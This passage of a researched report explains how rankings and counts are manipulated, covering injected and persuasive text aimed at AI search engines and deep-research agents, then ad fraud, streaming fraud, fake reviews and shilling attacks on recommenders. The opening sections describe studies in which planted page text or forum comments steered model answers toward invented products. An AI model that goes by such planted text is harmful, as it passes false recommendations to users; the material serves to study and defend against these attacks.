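Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues studied such injections on consumer product websites in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*. Martinez reports that the injections moved a target up by about three places on one of Perplexity's online models. The researchers gave the model the page addresses, so in this attack, too, the model didn't have to find the pages itself. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked Bing, Perplexity and chatbot plugins using pages they controlled. In one test, the share of answers recommending a fictitious camera rose from 34% to 59.4%. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) found strings of text that made a model favour a product, but they used a fictitious catalogue and did not test a commercial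 search tool. AI companies have changed their products since, so these figures show that the weakness existed, but not how large it is today.

An attacker can also steer an answer without giving the model commands. Models favour text that closely matches the question, so a shop that claims to "sell the best and cheapest smartphones" does well when someone asks for that, even if the claim is false. Nestaas and colleagues point out that ordinary search optimisation encourages matching the user's words, and that a filter for "overly convincing" text might have to judge whether the text is true. Martinez suggests asking whether a rewrite keeps the facts intact, uses genuine evidence, avoids hidden commands and discloses its commercial purpose. The first two questions are hard to answer automatically, but they help distinguish a clearer page from a more deceptive one.

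Text aimed at the model that writes the answer also gets past defences that stop older spam. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of manipulation in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. According to the summary by Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, traditional tricks mostly failed because the retrieval stage removed the pages, while manipulation aimed at the answer-writing model remained effective. This makes sense because AI search inherits two decades of spam filtering from ordinary search, and those filters were built to catch things like link farms, not fluent paragraphs on respectable sites.

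### Comments planted on popular forums

A manipulator can steer AI search answers without writing a new page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source AI agents that run many searches and compile a long report. Across 176 questions on 11 subjects, the agents repeatedly retrieved the same Reddit threads and YouTube videos, so running many searches does not necessarily dilute a single source. One agent retrieved the same video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

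The team then simulated an attack by intercepting the search results and adding about 13 words to one such page, for example a sentence praising a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs. When they did, 38% to 51% of their reports named the invented business or product. Invented roadside assistance services appeared in most of the reports that could have mentioned them, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%.

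All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. The team did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant putting false claims on the live web, so they could only count the sources those agents cite. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% from OpenAI's equivalent, which suggests that exposure varies widely between products.

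People are already trying this outside the laboratory. After a draft of the paper came out, several online communities told the team that they had been targeted by posts meant to influence AI answers, and a forum about medical supplements changed its moderation. Liu and colleagues found 13 firms that advertise GEO or closely related services. Starting prices for the English-language offers ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. Many of these firms may only monitor answers and tidy up their clients' pages.

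### Google's 2026 policy on AI answers

On 15 May 2026 Google changed its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change added no new rules but made clear that the existing ones also apply to AI answers. Sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from the results. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a BBC investigation had found that misleading pages could sway AI Overviews and other chatbots.

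Some of Google's old spam rules fit the new problem well, such as the ban on white text on a white background, which covers the crudest prompt injections. Planted comments are harder to deal with, as Southern (2026) points out in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Google lists forum comments with optimised links as spam, but a comment can steer an AI answer without a link. Google also usually penalises the site, and it can hardly demote all of Reddit over one planted restaurant recommendation.

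### Filters and their false positives

Removing all user-written pages stops the forum attack, but Zhang and colleagues found that it also made the reports worse. Simple filters for suspicious text did not reliably catch the planted sentences.

For a defence called GEO Defender, Li and colleagues trained a reranker to place original pages above versions rewritten by GEO software, and gave the answer-writing model a list of lessons about which sources to distrust. In tests with seven rewriting methods and five recent models, the share of answers that used the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. A filter for unnatural language had almost no effect, because the rewritten pages read well. A simple warning about manipulation helped somewhat with GPT-5.5, but also made it use much less of the honest material.

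GEO Defender largely preserved the use of other pages. But the rewritten pages in this test kept the facts of the originals, so the defence penalises a writing style rather than falsehood. An honest site that adds accurate statistics and clear references might be demoted too, and the test would not have counted this as an error because it treated only unoptimised pages as honest.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, describe a filter that uses a language model to check each product listing for five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads up to a verdict. In one of their examples, an engine hose rose from tenth place to first after its listing gained an invented customer's account of trying and rejecting rival hoses. The filter caught 89.6% of attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of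 those written as reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts as manipulated. Shortening or paraphrasing every listing blocked a similar share of attacks but pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the filter.

When manipulation is rare, even a 1.2% false positive rate can mean that most of the sellers the filter demotes have done nothing wrong. If 100 of 10,000 listings are manipulated, it catches about 93 of them and also flags about 119 honest ones. It performs worse on web pages, where it caught half of the reasoning attacks, and it rarely catches manipulative text that contains no argument. It flagged fewer than 1% of listings claiming that a product suits every conceivable user and purpose, and fewer than 3% of those with added statistics.

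## Click fraud and invented audiences in online advertising and streaming

A site that climbs a search ranking still needs visitors before it makes any money. In online advertising and music streaming, the count itself sets the payment, so anyone who can inflate the count can do without an audience. Advertisers want the attention of possible customers, but they pay for events that a computer can record:

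| What the advertiser pays for | How someone fakes it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions (ads loaded on a page) | Programs load pages that nobody sees | The site's owner, or whoever sold the owner the traffic |
| Clicks | Programs or hired workers click on ads | The site showing the ad, or a rival of the advertiser |
| App installs | Imitation phones install the app, or another app sends a false click to claim credit for a real install | The publisher or network that says it found the user |
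| Completed video views | Programs play the video to the end in a hidden window | The site's owner, or whoever sold the owner the traffic |

A competitor may click on an advertiser's ads to drain its budget. Suppose a plumber pays $5 a click and sets a daily limit of $50. Ten clicks from a competitor use up that limit and remove the plumber's ad for the rest of the day. The ad network pays the competitor nothing, so tracing payments won't reveal who did it.

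Selling traffic is a separate business. Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) explains that fraudsters commonly sell bot visits to publishers who want a bigger audience and don't know the visitors are programs.

### How a fake impression gets paid for

Software sells most online ad space by auction in the milliseconds before a page loads. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022), in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, describe the chain of firms involved. A fake impression passes along it like this:

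1. A program on a rented server opens a blank page and gives its address as that of a well-known newspaper. This is called domain spoofing.
2. A supply-side platform, which sells space for publishers, offers the slot on an ad exchange. The exchange sends out a bid request with the claimed site, details of the supposed viewer and a seller ID, which identifies the account to pay.
3. Demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers, bid according to what they know about the site and the viewer. A newspaper reader in an American city attracts a good price.
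4. The winning ad loads in the program's browser. The program plays the video, and the ad's tracking code records a view.
5. The advertiser pays. Firms along the chain take their cuts, and the rest goes to the account behind the seller ID. The newspaper gets nothing.

At $13 per thousand views, a typical price for video ads in 2016, an advertiser loses 1.3 cents on each fake view. Fraudsters therefore need enormous volume, but small losses spread over many companies are hard to notice. The firms between advertiser and publisher also take a cut of the payment for fake views, so they have less reason to look for them.

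### Methbot and 3ve

Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian who called himself the "king of fraud", ran the Methbot scheme through a purported advertising network from September 2014 to December 2016. According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, he rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centres. The servers loaded real ads on blank pages disguised as the sites of over 6,000 publishers, including the New York Times.

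Billions of views from a few data centres would have looked suspicious, so Zhukov leased more than 765,000 IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) and registered them in the names of major American internet providers. Each server could then pass for many households. The bots scrolled, paused videos halfway, accepted cookies and appeared to be logged in to Facebook.

Companies paid more than $7 million for these views, and Zhukov kept over $4.8 million of it. A jury convicted him in May 2021. Later that year a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million.

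Google and the security firm White Ops found the ad fraud scheme 3ve while assessing the damage from Methbot. It consisted of three linked operations. One ran bots in data centres but routed their traffic through infected computers and hijacked corporate IP addresses. Another opened hidden browser windows on up to 700,000 infected home and office computers at a time. The third hid its data centres behind the IP addresses of other data centres, a method that was easier to detect but could carry more traffic. At its peak, 3ve sent at least 3 billion bid requests a day and sold ad space through more than 60,000 accounts.

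An infected home computer makes an excellent fake identity because the household and its internet connection are real. The operators also tested this disguise by having their servers check whether security companies had flagged each infected machine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*.

Google and White Ops watched 3ve for months without alerting its operators, because blocking its addresses would have stopped it only until they found new ones. Meanwhile, the two companies shielded their own customers and passed their findings to the police. After the coordinated takedown in 2018, 3ve's bid requests fell almost to zero within 18 hours.

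Advertisers had paid more than $29 million for views by the infected computers. Two of the three men charged over that operation, Sergey Ovsyannikov and Yevgeniy Timchenko, pleaded guilty and were sentenced. The third, Aleksandr Isaev, was still at large in May 2022, when the US Department of Justice announced in *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* that Switzerland had handed over $15.1 million of the proceeds.

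### What ads.txt stopped

Both schemes worked because buyers couldn't check whether a seller had the right to sell a newspaper's ad space. In 2017 an industry body, the IAB Tech Lab, introduced ads.txt, a plain text file that a publisher posts on its own site to list the accounts that may sell its ad space. If a bid request names the newspaper but carries a seller ID that isn't in the newspaper's file, the buyer can refuse it. A forger would have to break into the newspaper's site to change the list.

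More than 500,000 domains had an ads.txt file by November 2018. In early 2018, 80.3% of 3ve's bid requests came from sellers not authorised in the relevant file, so those requests would have failed if every buyer had checked. AdExchanger's *How Ads.txt Took Down 3ve, As The FBI Took Down Its Creators* reports that 3ve had to move to obscure domains, which were less attractive to advertisers. There is some evidence that it also moved into mobile apps, where ads.txt did not yet work.

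Almost a fifth of 3ve's requests came from authorised sellers. The file identifies the seller but not the viewer, so a site that buys bot visits and sells its own ad space passes the check. A dishonest dealer can also persuade a publisher to list it as an authorised seller.

A site that an ad exchange would reject can also sell ads through an approved site's account. In this practice, known as dark pooling, unrelated sites share a seller ID. Buyers can't simply reject every shared ID, because a company with several sites may use one for all of them. *The Devil is in the Details* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) examined ads.txt files from 456,971 domains and found 185,535 IDs that more than one site listed as its own direct account. Half of these IDs were shared by four sites or fewer, which fits ordinary common ownership. But the median was about 336 sites for groups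 that included a known misinformation site and 645 for those with a piracy site, and a single owner is unlikely to control so many. The audiences may be real in these cases, but the seller has misrepresented the kind of site they are reading.

### Detecting invalid traffic and estimating its size

Invalid traffic is the industry's term for views and clicks that should not count because no interested person was behind them. It includes fraud as well as traffic from harmless crawlers, such as those that index pages for search engines. Filters remove the easy cases using lists of known bots and data-centre addresses. For the rest, they check for signs such as too many requests from one address, a browser that misreports what it is, or unnatural mouse movement.

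Methbot's operators reverse-engineered anti-fraud tools and forged the data showing advertisers that their ads had reached people, according to Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Run Record-Breaking Online Ad-Fraud Operation*. Google and White Ops suggest a rough test advertisers can use to check a fraud filter. Bots often click on ads, so removing them should lower the click rate. If reported fraud falls but the click rate doesn't, the filter is probably missing the bots.

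Undetected bots are recorded as people, so there is little reliable data for estimating the total cost of ad fraud. Published figures vary widely. Krebs on Security, a news site, cited an estimate of $7 billion a year in 2016. Papadogiannakis and colleagues cite one study estimating that fraud takes a third of all advertising spending, and a forecast that its cost will grow to $100 billion. A third of the market, which they put at $500 billion, would already exceed that forecast at over $160 billion.

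Methbot is a rare case where an estimate of ad fraud can be compared with evidence from a trial. In 2016 White Ops estimated that the scheme could earn $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day, by multiplying the number of video ads the bots could load by an average price of $13 per thousand. Prosecutors later put the victims' payments at a little over $7 million for more than two years. At White Ops' lowest estimate, the scheme would have earned that in three days. The true total may be higher, because prosecutors count only what they can prove. But the size of the gap suggests that most of those views earned far less than the average price or were never paid for.

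Estimates of 3ve's size also depended on where one counted. A single buying platform might have seen 3 billion of its bid requests a day, while the whole supply chain carried more than 12 billion, partly because sellers pass the same ad slot through several auctions. Neither figure measures how many ads anyone bought. A Google manager estimated that 3ve accounted for 1% to 2% of all bid requests.

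White Ops sold bot detection, as do many of the firms that publish fraud estimates, and high estimates help them sell it. Google has the opposite interest when it describes its own ad network, since a high fraud rate would put buyers off. Neither motive proves a number wrong, but readers should check whether it measures requests, views or money.

### Do verification firms catch the bots?

Advertisers pay verification firms to check where their ads appear and whether people see them. Vekaria and colleagues tested the placement checks indirectly by visiting misinformation sites, where they found ads from 55 reputable brands, including Nike and Microsoft. The brands that replied to the researchers were generally unaware that their ads ran there, although several used a service meant to keep them off such sites.

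In March 2025 Adalytics, a firm that audits online advertising, published a test of bot detection. It used recordings of page visits by known bots, including those of HTTP Archive, which tracks how websites are built, and URLScan, a security service. Researchers usually can't confirm which visitors are bots, but here every visitor was known to be one. Adalytics found many ads from large brands in the recordings, even where advertisers or sellers used tools from DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science or HUMAN Security (formerly White Ops).

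DoubleVerify called the findings misleading and sued Adalytics that May. It argued that it removes such views from the bill after the ad has run, which Adalytics could not see. Both accounts could be true, because a recording shows that an ad reached a bot, but only the invoices show whether the advertiser paid. These bots also did little to hide, so the test is better evidence of how well basic filtering works than of how well defences would work against an operation like 3ve.

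AI agents that browse for real users make the distinction between valid and invalid traffic less clear. Suppose someone asks an agent to find running shoes, and it opens ten shops' pages with ads on them. No person sees the ads, so the traffic is invalid by the usual definition. But a real customer is about to spend money, and an ad might affect what the agent recommends. An agent running in the customer's own browser also has a household IP address and a genuine login, both of which Methbot had to forge. A filter that blocks such agents may lose the shop a sale, but one that counts them as people lets a fraudster send thousands of agents with no shopper behind them.

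### Streaming royalties

Music services face the same problem with plays. Most of them set aside a share of their revenue as a royalty pool and divide it in proportion to streams. This is the pro-rata system:

payment to an artist = pool × artist's streams / all streams

Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play songs 200 million times, so each stream earns half a cent. A fraudster adds 2 million fake streams and collects about $9,900. An artist with a million genuine streams now gets $4,950 instead of $5,000. The service still pays out $1 million, so other musicians bear the whole loss, in amounts few of them would notice.

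In October 2017, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, emailed himself a similar calculation, which the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) reproduces. He had 1,040 bot accounts, and each could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent a stream, the 661,440 daily plays would bring in $3,307, or $1.2 million a year. Each account could earn about $95 a month, and Smith bought family plans to keep the subscription cost down. A service could remove this profit by dividing each subscriber's fee among only the artists that subscriber plays, because a bot account would then never earn more than its own subscription.

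Smith's accounts used false names, and he hid the fact that they all ran from his home. His main difficulty was finding enough music. A billion plays of one unknown song would have attracted attention, but they might go unnoticed if spread over tens of thousands of songs. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote in 2019. By then he had an arrangement with the head of an AI music company, who supplied thousands of songs a week in return for a share of the takings. Smith gave them random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands".

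Smith kept the scheme going until 2024 despite several early warnings. In March 2018, a distributor told him that one song showed signs of abuse. That October, it planned to withdraw all his releases. A streaming service also raised concerns in 2019, but Smith denied all the accusations. His bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). He once boasted of earning $12 million from 4 billion streams, and at that rate the month's streams would have earned about $240,000.

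Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to return $8 million. His was the first conviction for streaming fraud in the United States. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, though prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists, Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. That argument can't be right under a pro-rata system, since every dollar Smith received came out of a pool that belonged to others.

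AI has since made songs far easier to produce. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to its October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams, but Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fake. It also labels AI tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations and plans to let users hide them from searches. In July it announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or left unplayed for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*).

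Like the ad verification firms, Deezer now sells its detection tool, so it benefits if other services worry about AI fraud. Its 85% figure is also a share of streams, which a few heavily botted tracks could dominate, and doesn't mean that 85% of the people who upload AI music are cheating. Detecting AI music is also different from detecting fake listeners, since Smith's bots were still playing songs made by people in 2017.

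## Fake reviews on shopping and travel sites

A fake stream earns a royalty even if nobody hears the song, but a fake review earns nothing until it helps to sell something. Suppose a kettle has 20 honest reviews averaging 3.6 stars, and its seller buys 20 five-star reviews. The total rises from 72 stars to 172, and the average over 40 reviews is 4.3. In general, a seller with n honest reviews averaging a stars who wants an average of b must buy

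k = n × (b − a) / (5 − b)

five-star reviews. Reaching 4.6 would take 50 fakes, because each one adds less as the average nears five. With 500 honest reviews, even 4.3 would take 500 fakes, so products with few reviews are the cheapest to game.

A better rating increases a product's sales because shoppers read it as a sign of quality and because the site's search engine probably moves the product up the results, where more people see it. Ratings also feed into recommender systems and AI shopping answers.

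### Buying reviews through Facebook

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. From October 2019 to June 2020, the assistants picked posts more or less at random, found the products on Amazon and noted when each seller started and stopped recruiting. The team tracked the reviews, prices, search positions and sales ranks of about 1,500 products. On a typical day in 2020, they found 23 groups with about 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

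A seller posts a product photo and some search words, but no link, to avoid alerting Amazon. A reviewer finds the product, buys it at full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, ideally with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. About 15% of products came with a bonus on top of the refund, averaging $6.24. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase".

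Each fake review costs the seller the product's manufacturing cost, plus sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. Sherry He and colleagues compare two products that both sell for $25, one of which costs $15 to make and the other $20. If Amazon takes 8%, a fake review costs the first seller about $19. An ordinary sale earns that seller $8, so 2.4 extra sales cover the cost of the review. The second seller pays about $24 per review and earns $3 per sale, so needs 8.1 extra sales. At the same price, the seller whose product is cheaper to make gains more from cheating. This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, but the team saw little sign of Amazon banning sellers or removing their products.

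After the recruiting of paid reviewers began, the weekly average of new ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Ratings began slipping back after two weeks. Search position improved by about a third, and that gain lasted much longer. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week, but some of those buyers were the paid reviewers.

Many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of the reviews. Amazon unintentionally provided a better test in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had begun recruiting around then and got little or no increase in reviews. He and colleagues compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had recruited at other times.

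Amazon's sales rank gives the best-selling product the number 1, so lower is better. The number rose by about 22% for the unlucky products, continuing the kind of decline that often came before a purchase of fake reviews, and fell by about 16% for the others. The combined effect was a number roughly 31% lower than it would have been without the fakes. When the team repeated the comparison with false purge dates four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared. The unlucky group is small, and its products were older and had more reviews, so the team matched similar products before comparing them. Because the unlucky sellers had also recruited paid buyers, the comparison should remove at least some of the reviewers' own purchases from the effect.

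Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers. But half of the deletions took more than 53 days, and half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. A seller could profit from the reviews well before losing them.

### Could fake reviews work like advertising?

Some economists have argued that fake reviews can help shoppers. A new product without reviews struggles to sell, and without sales it gets no reviews. The maker of a good product could buy a few fake reviews and then earn honest praise, while real customers would soon expose a bad product. In a 2006 model by Dellarocas, better sellers buy more fakes, which makes ratings more informative, if each further gain in rating brings a larger gain in sales than the last. That condition is plausible on a site where the top search results attract most of the buyers. In a model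 Mayzlin published the same year, the makers of worse products spend more on fakes.

The Amazon evidence mostly supports Mayzlin. Sellers recruited reviewers in the first week on sale for only 17 of the 1,500 products, and in the first month for only 94. The typical product was five months old and already had 45 reviews. However, these products averaged 4.4 stars when the team first saw this recruiting, slightly more than their competitors, although earlier campaigns may have inflated that figure.

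*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account of the study by He and colleagues, reports that weekly ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks after sellers stopped buying reviews, ending lower than before the campaigns. Sales also fell, and the share of one-star reviews rose, most of all for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months after the campaigns for these newer products ended, more than a fifth of their new ratings were one-star. If good new products had been using fake reviews to get started, this group's ratings should have held up best.

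Before the campaigns, customers who left one-star reviews tended to mention quirks of particular products, while later ones more often said that the product broke, stopped working or was a waste of money. Some of these later customers may have been trying to lower an inflated rating, but they had still expected a better product.

Rewards for reviews may work differently when they don't depend on whether the review is positive. Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020) studied such a system on the Chinese site Taobao and found that high-quality sellers chose to use it, which made the market more efficient.

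The average harm to shoppers may be fairly small. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) modeled the Amazon market and estimated the net loss at about $0.24, or 1% of the median price. Fake reviews mislead people into buying worse products, and the typical seller who uses them can charge $0.23 more. But shoppers who distrust ratings give more weight to price, which pushes sellers to compete, and the typical product without fake reviews becomes $0.06 cheaper. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson and colleagues, 2022) estimated a much larger loss, 12 cents per dollar spent, from an experiment in which 10,000 people in the UK chose among five equally priced products. That estimate covers only the direct effect of being misled, not any change in prices.

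It is less clear whether Amazon benefits from removing fake reviews. The 2024 version of the model implied that Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating them, whereas the 2025 version of *Misinformation and Mistrust* concludes that fakes ultimately harm the platform. According to a research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review, removing fakes quietly costs the most in the short run, because it ends the cheats' inflated sales without persuading anyone to trust the ratings more. In the model, the most lucrative policy is to convince the public that policing is strict while blocking only enough fakes to be believed. This is an incentive, not evidence that Amazon acts on it. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fakes up, Osborne (2026) reports in *Five Stars Only*, but has made no finding against the company.

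### Hotels, restaurants and fake complaints

On Amazon, a seller must pay a rival's full price to post a verified one-star review of its product, but on a site where anyone can post, a fake complaint costs no more than fake praise. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) used a similar difference between two travel sites to look for fakes without having to identify individual ones. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through its site, while TripAdvisor accepted them from anyone. The paper compared the two sites' reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large American cities.

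Mayzlin and colleagues expected small owners to cheat more than large ones. A fake review helps one hotel, but if the owner gets caught, the scandal can hurt every hotel in the group. After an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited positive reviews, for example, TripAdvisor also removed reviews from other hotels in its group. The average hotel in the study had 120 TripAdvisor reviews. The researchers estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to one of these independent hotels had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour.

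This method assumes that the two sites' users don't differ in how much they like small, independent hotels. In its reply, quoted in PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews*, TripAdvisor pointed to the personal service and value that its travellers report. That might explain extra praise for the independents, but it doesn't explain extra complaints about neighbouring hotels.

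*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied restaurant reviews on Yelp and treated those that Yelp's filter had set aside as probable fakes. These were more common for restaurants that had low ratings, were independent or faced more close competitors. The result depends on the accuracy of Yelp's filter, but it agrees with the hotel study's findings on independent businesses and competition.

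Scammers also use fake complaints to extort money. In 2025 they posted one-star reviews of small businesses on Google Maps and demanded money to stop, according to The Star's *Small businesses face a new threat* (2025). One contractor ended the messages by removing her mobile number from her business pages. An account used to attack her had also been used against more than 30 other businesses.

### Detecting fakes by text, timing and reviewer

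Early detectors looked for signs of fakery in the writing. In 2011 Ott and colleagues paid people to invent hotel reviews and found that genuine ones included more about the layout of rooms and buildings. But Mayzlin and colleagues point out that the hired writers had never seen the hotels, while an employee faking a review would know the layout well. Hollenbeck makes a similar point about Amazon in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, saying that paid reviewers take care to sound authentic because they want their money. The reviews Amazon deleted were longer on average than those it kept and had nearly twice as many photos, because sellers had asked for long reviews with photos. Yelp's filter, by contrast, was less likely to catch long reviews.

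Language models have made plausible text almost free to produce. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that people could tell real reviews from machine-written ones with only 50.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Language models did no better. People were too suspicious of praise and tended to believe fake complaints, while the models took most reviews to be real. Newer models may be better at spotting fakes, but they also write better ones. A purpose-built detector did well in a 2022 test by Salminen and colleagues, but later work suggests that such tools can fail when the fakes come from an unknown model.

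Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites now depend on trustworthy checks that the reviewer bought the product. Such checks make manipulation more expensive, but sellers who bought fake reviews through Facebook got round them by paying for real purchases. In the Amazon data, 98% of the deleted reviews came from verified buyers, compared with 96% of the rest.

Timing and reviewers' histories can help expose fake reviews, however well they are written. Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, says that when Google detects a sudden spike in spam reviews, it will remove them, pause new reviews of the business and alert the owner. Sellers can get round this by buying fake reviews gradually, but their ratings then rise more slowly. A reviewer's history is harder to disguise because recruiters reuse the same people. Amazon's purge in March 2020 was concentrated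 on particular reviewers rather than particular products, and the account used to attack more than 30 businesses left a similar pattern in its review history.

Shoppers have little of this information. In *Fake and misleading reviews* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority still advises them to trust their instincts if a review feels too slick, but they have little reason to, given the finding that people spot fakes about as well as a coin toss would. Its better tip is to read the three- and four-star reviews, since few people would pay for those.

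### How many fakes the sites catch

The review site Trustpilot says it removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of those submitted, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). The share was 7.4% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2023, according to Trustpilot's announcement in SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. Google says it blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews on Maps in 2025 and published over a billion. The 292 million figure covers all reviews that broke its rules, including genuine ones.

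These are the companies' own counts of what they caught. Trustpilot's rising share could mean more fakes, better detection or more honest reviews deleted by mistake, and outsiders can't tell which. A British government study in 2023 estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake. The CMA also repeats a claim that up to half of all online reviews are fake, but that figure comes from Truth Engine, a company whose business is checking reviews.

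### The law and the Singapore case

American regulators pursued fake reviews under general consumer law before they had a rule against them. In February 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a weight-loss supplement firm that had bought reviews on Amazon. An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The FTC can seek a civil penalty for each knowing violation. The rule doesn't make a site liable merely for hosting other people's fake reviews.

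Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones since 6 April 2025. It also requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them, according to Bristows' *The CMA's crackdown on fake reviews continues*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide whether a firm has broken the law without going to court, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

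After a three-month grace period, the CMA checked more than 100 businesses' websites and found that over half had no adequate policy on fake reviews, the law firm EM Law (2025) reports. It wrote to 54 firms, and 90% made changes. In March 2026 it opened investigations into five companies. It is investigating whether the funeral company Dignity had staff praise its crematoria, and whether the food company Pasta Evangelists offered discounts for five-star reviews. It is also investigating whether Autotrader and the review firm Feefo left out one-star reviews, and whether Just Eat's system inflated some restaurants' scores. All five cases were still open in mid-October, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026).

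On 30 September 2026 Singapore's competition and consumer watchdog announced action against Julian Tung Yan Kai, who had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including funeral companies, hair studios and restaurants. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that packages cost S$139 to S$219. An online dashboard used AI to generate new reviews from a client's real four- and five-star Google reviews. The AI varied the style, added local details and small flaws, and sometimes made the supposed customer sceptical at first. Clients could edit the drafts before people recruited on Telegram posted them.

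Tung also promised to replace reviews that a site removed, up to 30% of the number bought, a guarantee that makes sense only if most of the fakes stay up.

Tung and 45 of the 47 businesses in the first phase of the case admitted their part and agreed to stop. The 45 businesses must find and remove their fake reviews and display a public apology for six months. The other two refused the watchdog's terms and remain under investigation.

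## Fake user profiles in recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what each person will like and uses those predictions to choose what to show them, whereas a star rating is the same for every shopper. It bases the predictions on other people's behaviour, so anyone who can create fake user profiles can influence them. Researchers call this a shilling attack, or data poisoning when the false data is used to train a model. The attack can promote an item (a push attack) or demote it (a nuke attack).

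### Predicting a rating from similar users

Collaborative filtering assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. In the user-based version, the system finds the users whose ratings are most similar to Alice's, known as her neighbours, and combines their ratings of a film she hasn't seen:

predicted rating = Alice's average + [the sum of w(v) × (r(v) − a(v)) over all neighbours v] / [the sum of w(v)]

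Here r(v) is neighbour v's rating of the film, a(v) is that neighbour's average rating of everything, and w(v) is how similar the neighbour's tastes are to Alice's. Subtracting the averages adjusts for some people giving higher ratings than others.

Suppose Alice has three equally similar neighbours who rate a film 2, 3 and 2. If everybody has the same average rating, the averages cancel out and the prediction is 7/3, or 2.33. Someone then injects three fake profiles that are just as similar to Alice and rate the film 5. The prediction rises to 22/6, or 3.67. If the system uses only the three closest neighbours and the fake profiles match Alice slightly better than the real ones, the fakes replace the real neighbours and the prediction becomes 5.

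In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) repeated some of their attacks with 500 neighbours instead of 20. The larger group was slightly easier to manipulate, although using more neighbours might seem safer.

### What goes into a fake profile

The attacker wants each fake to resemble as many real users as possible. A profile has four parts:

- the target item, which gets the highest rating, or the lowest in a nuke attack
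- selected items, which the attacker picks for a particular effect
- filler items, usually random, which give the profile something in common with real users
- all other items, which the profile leaves unrated

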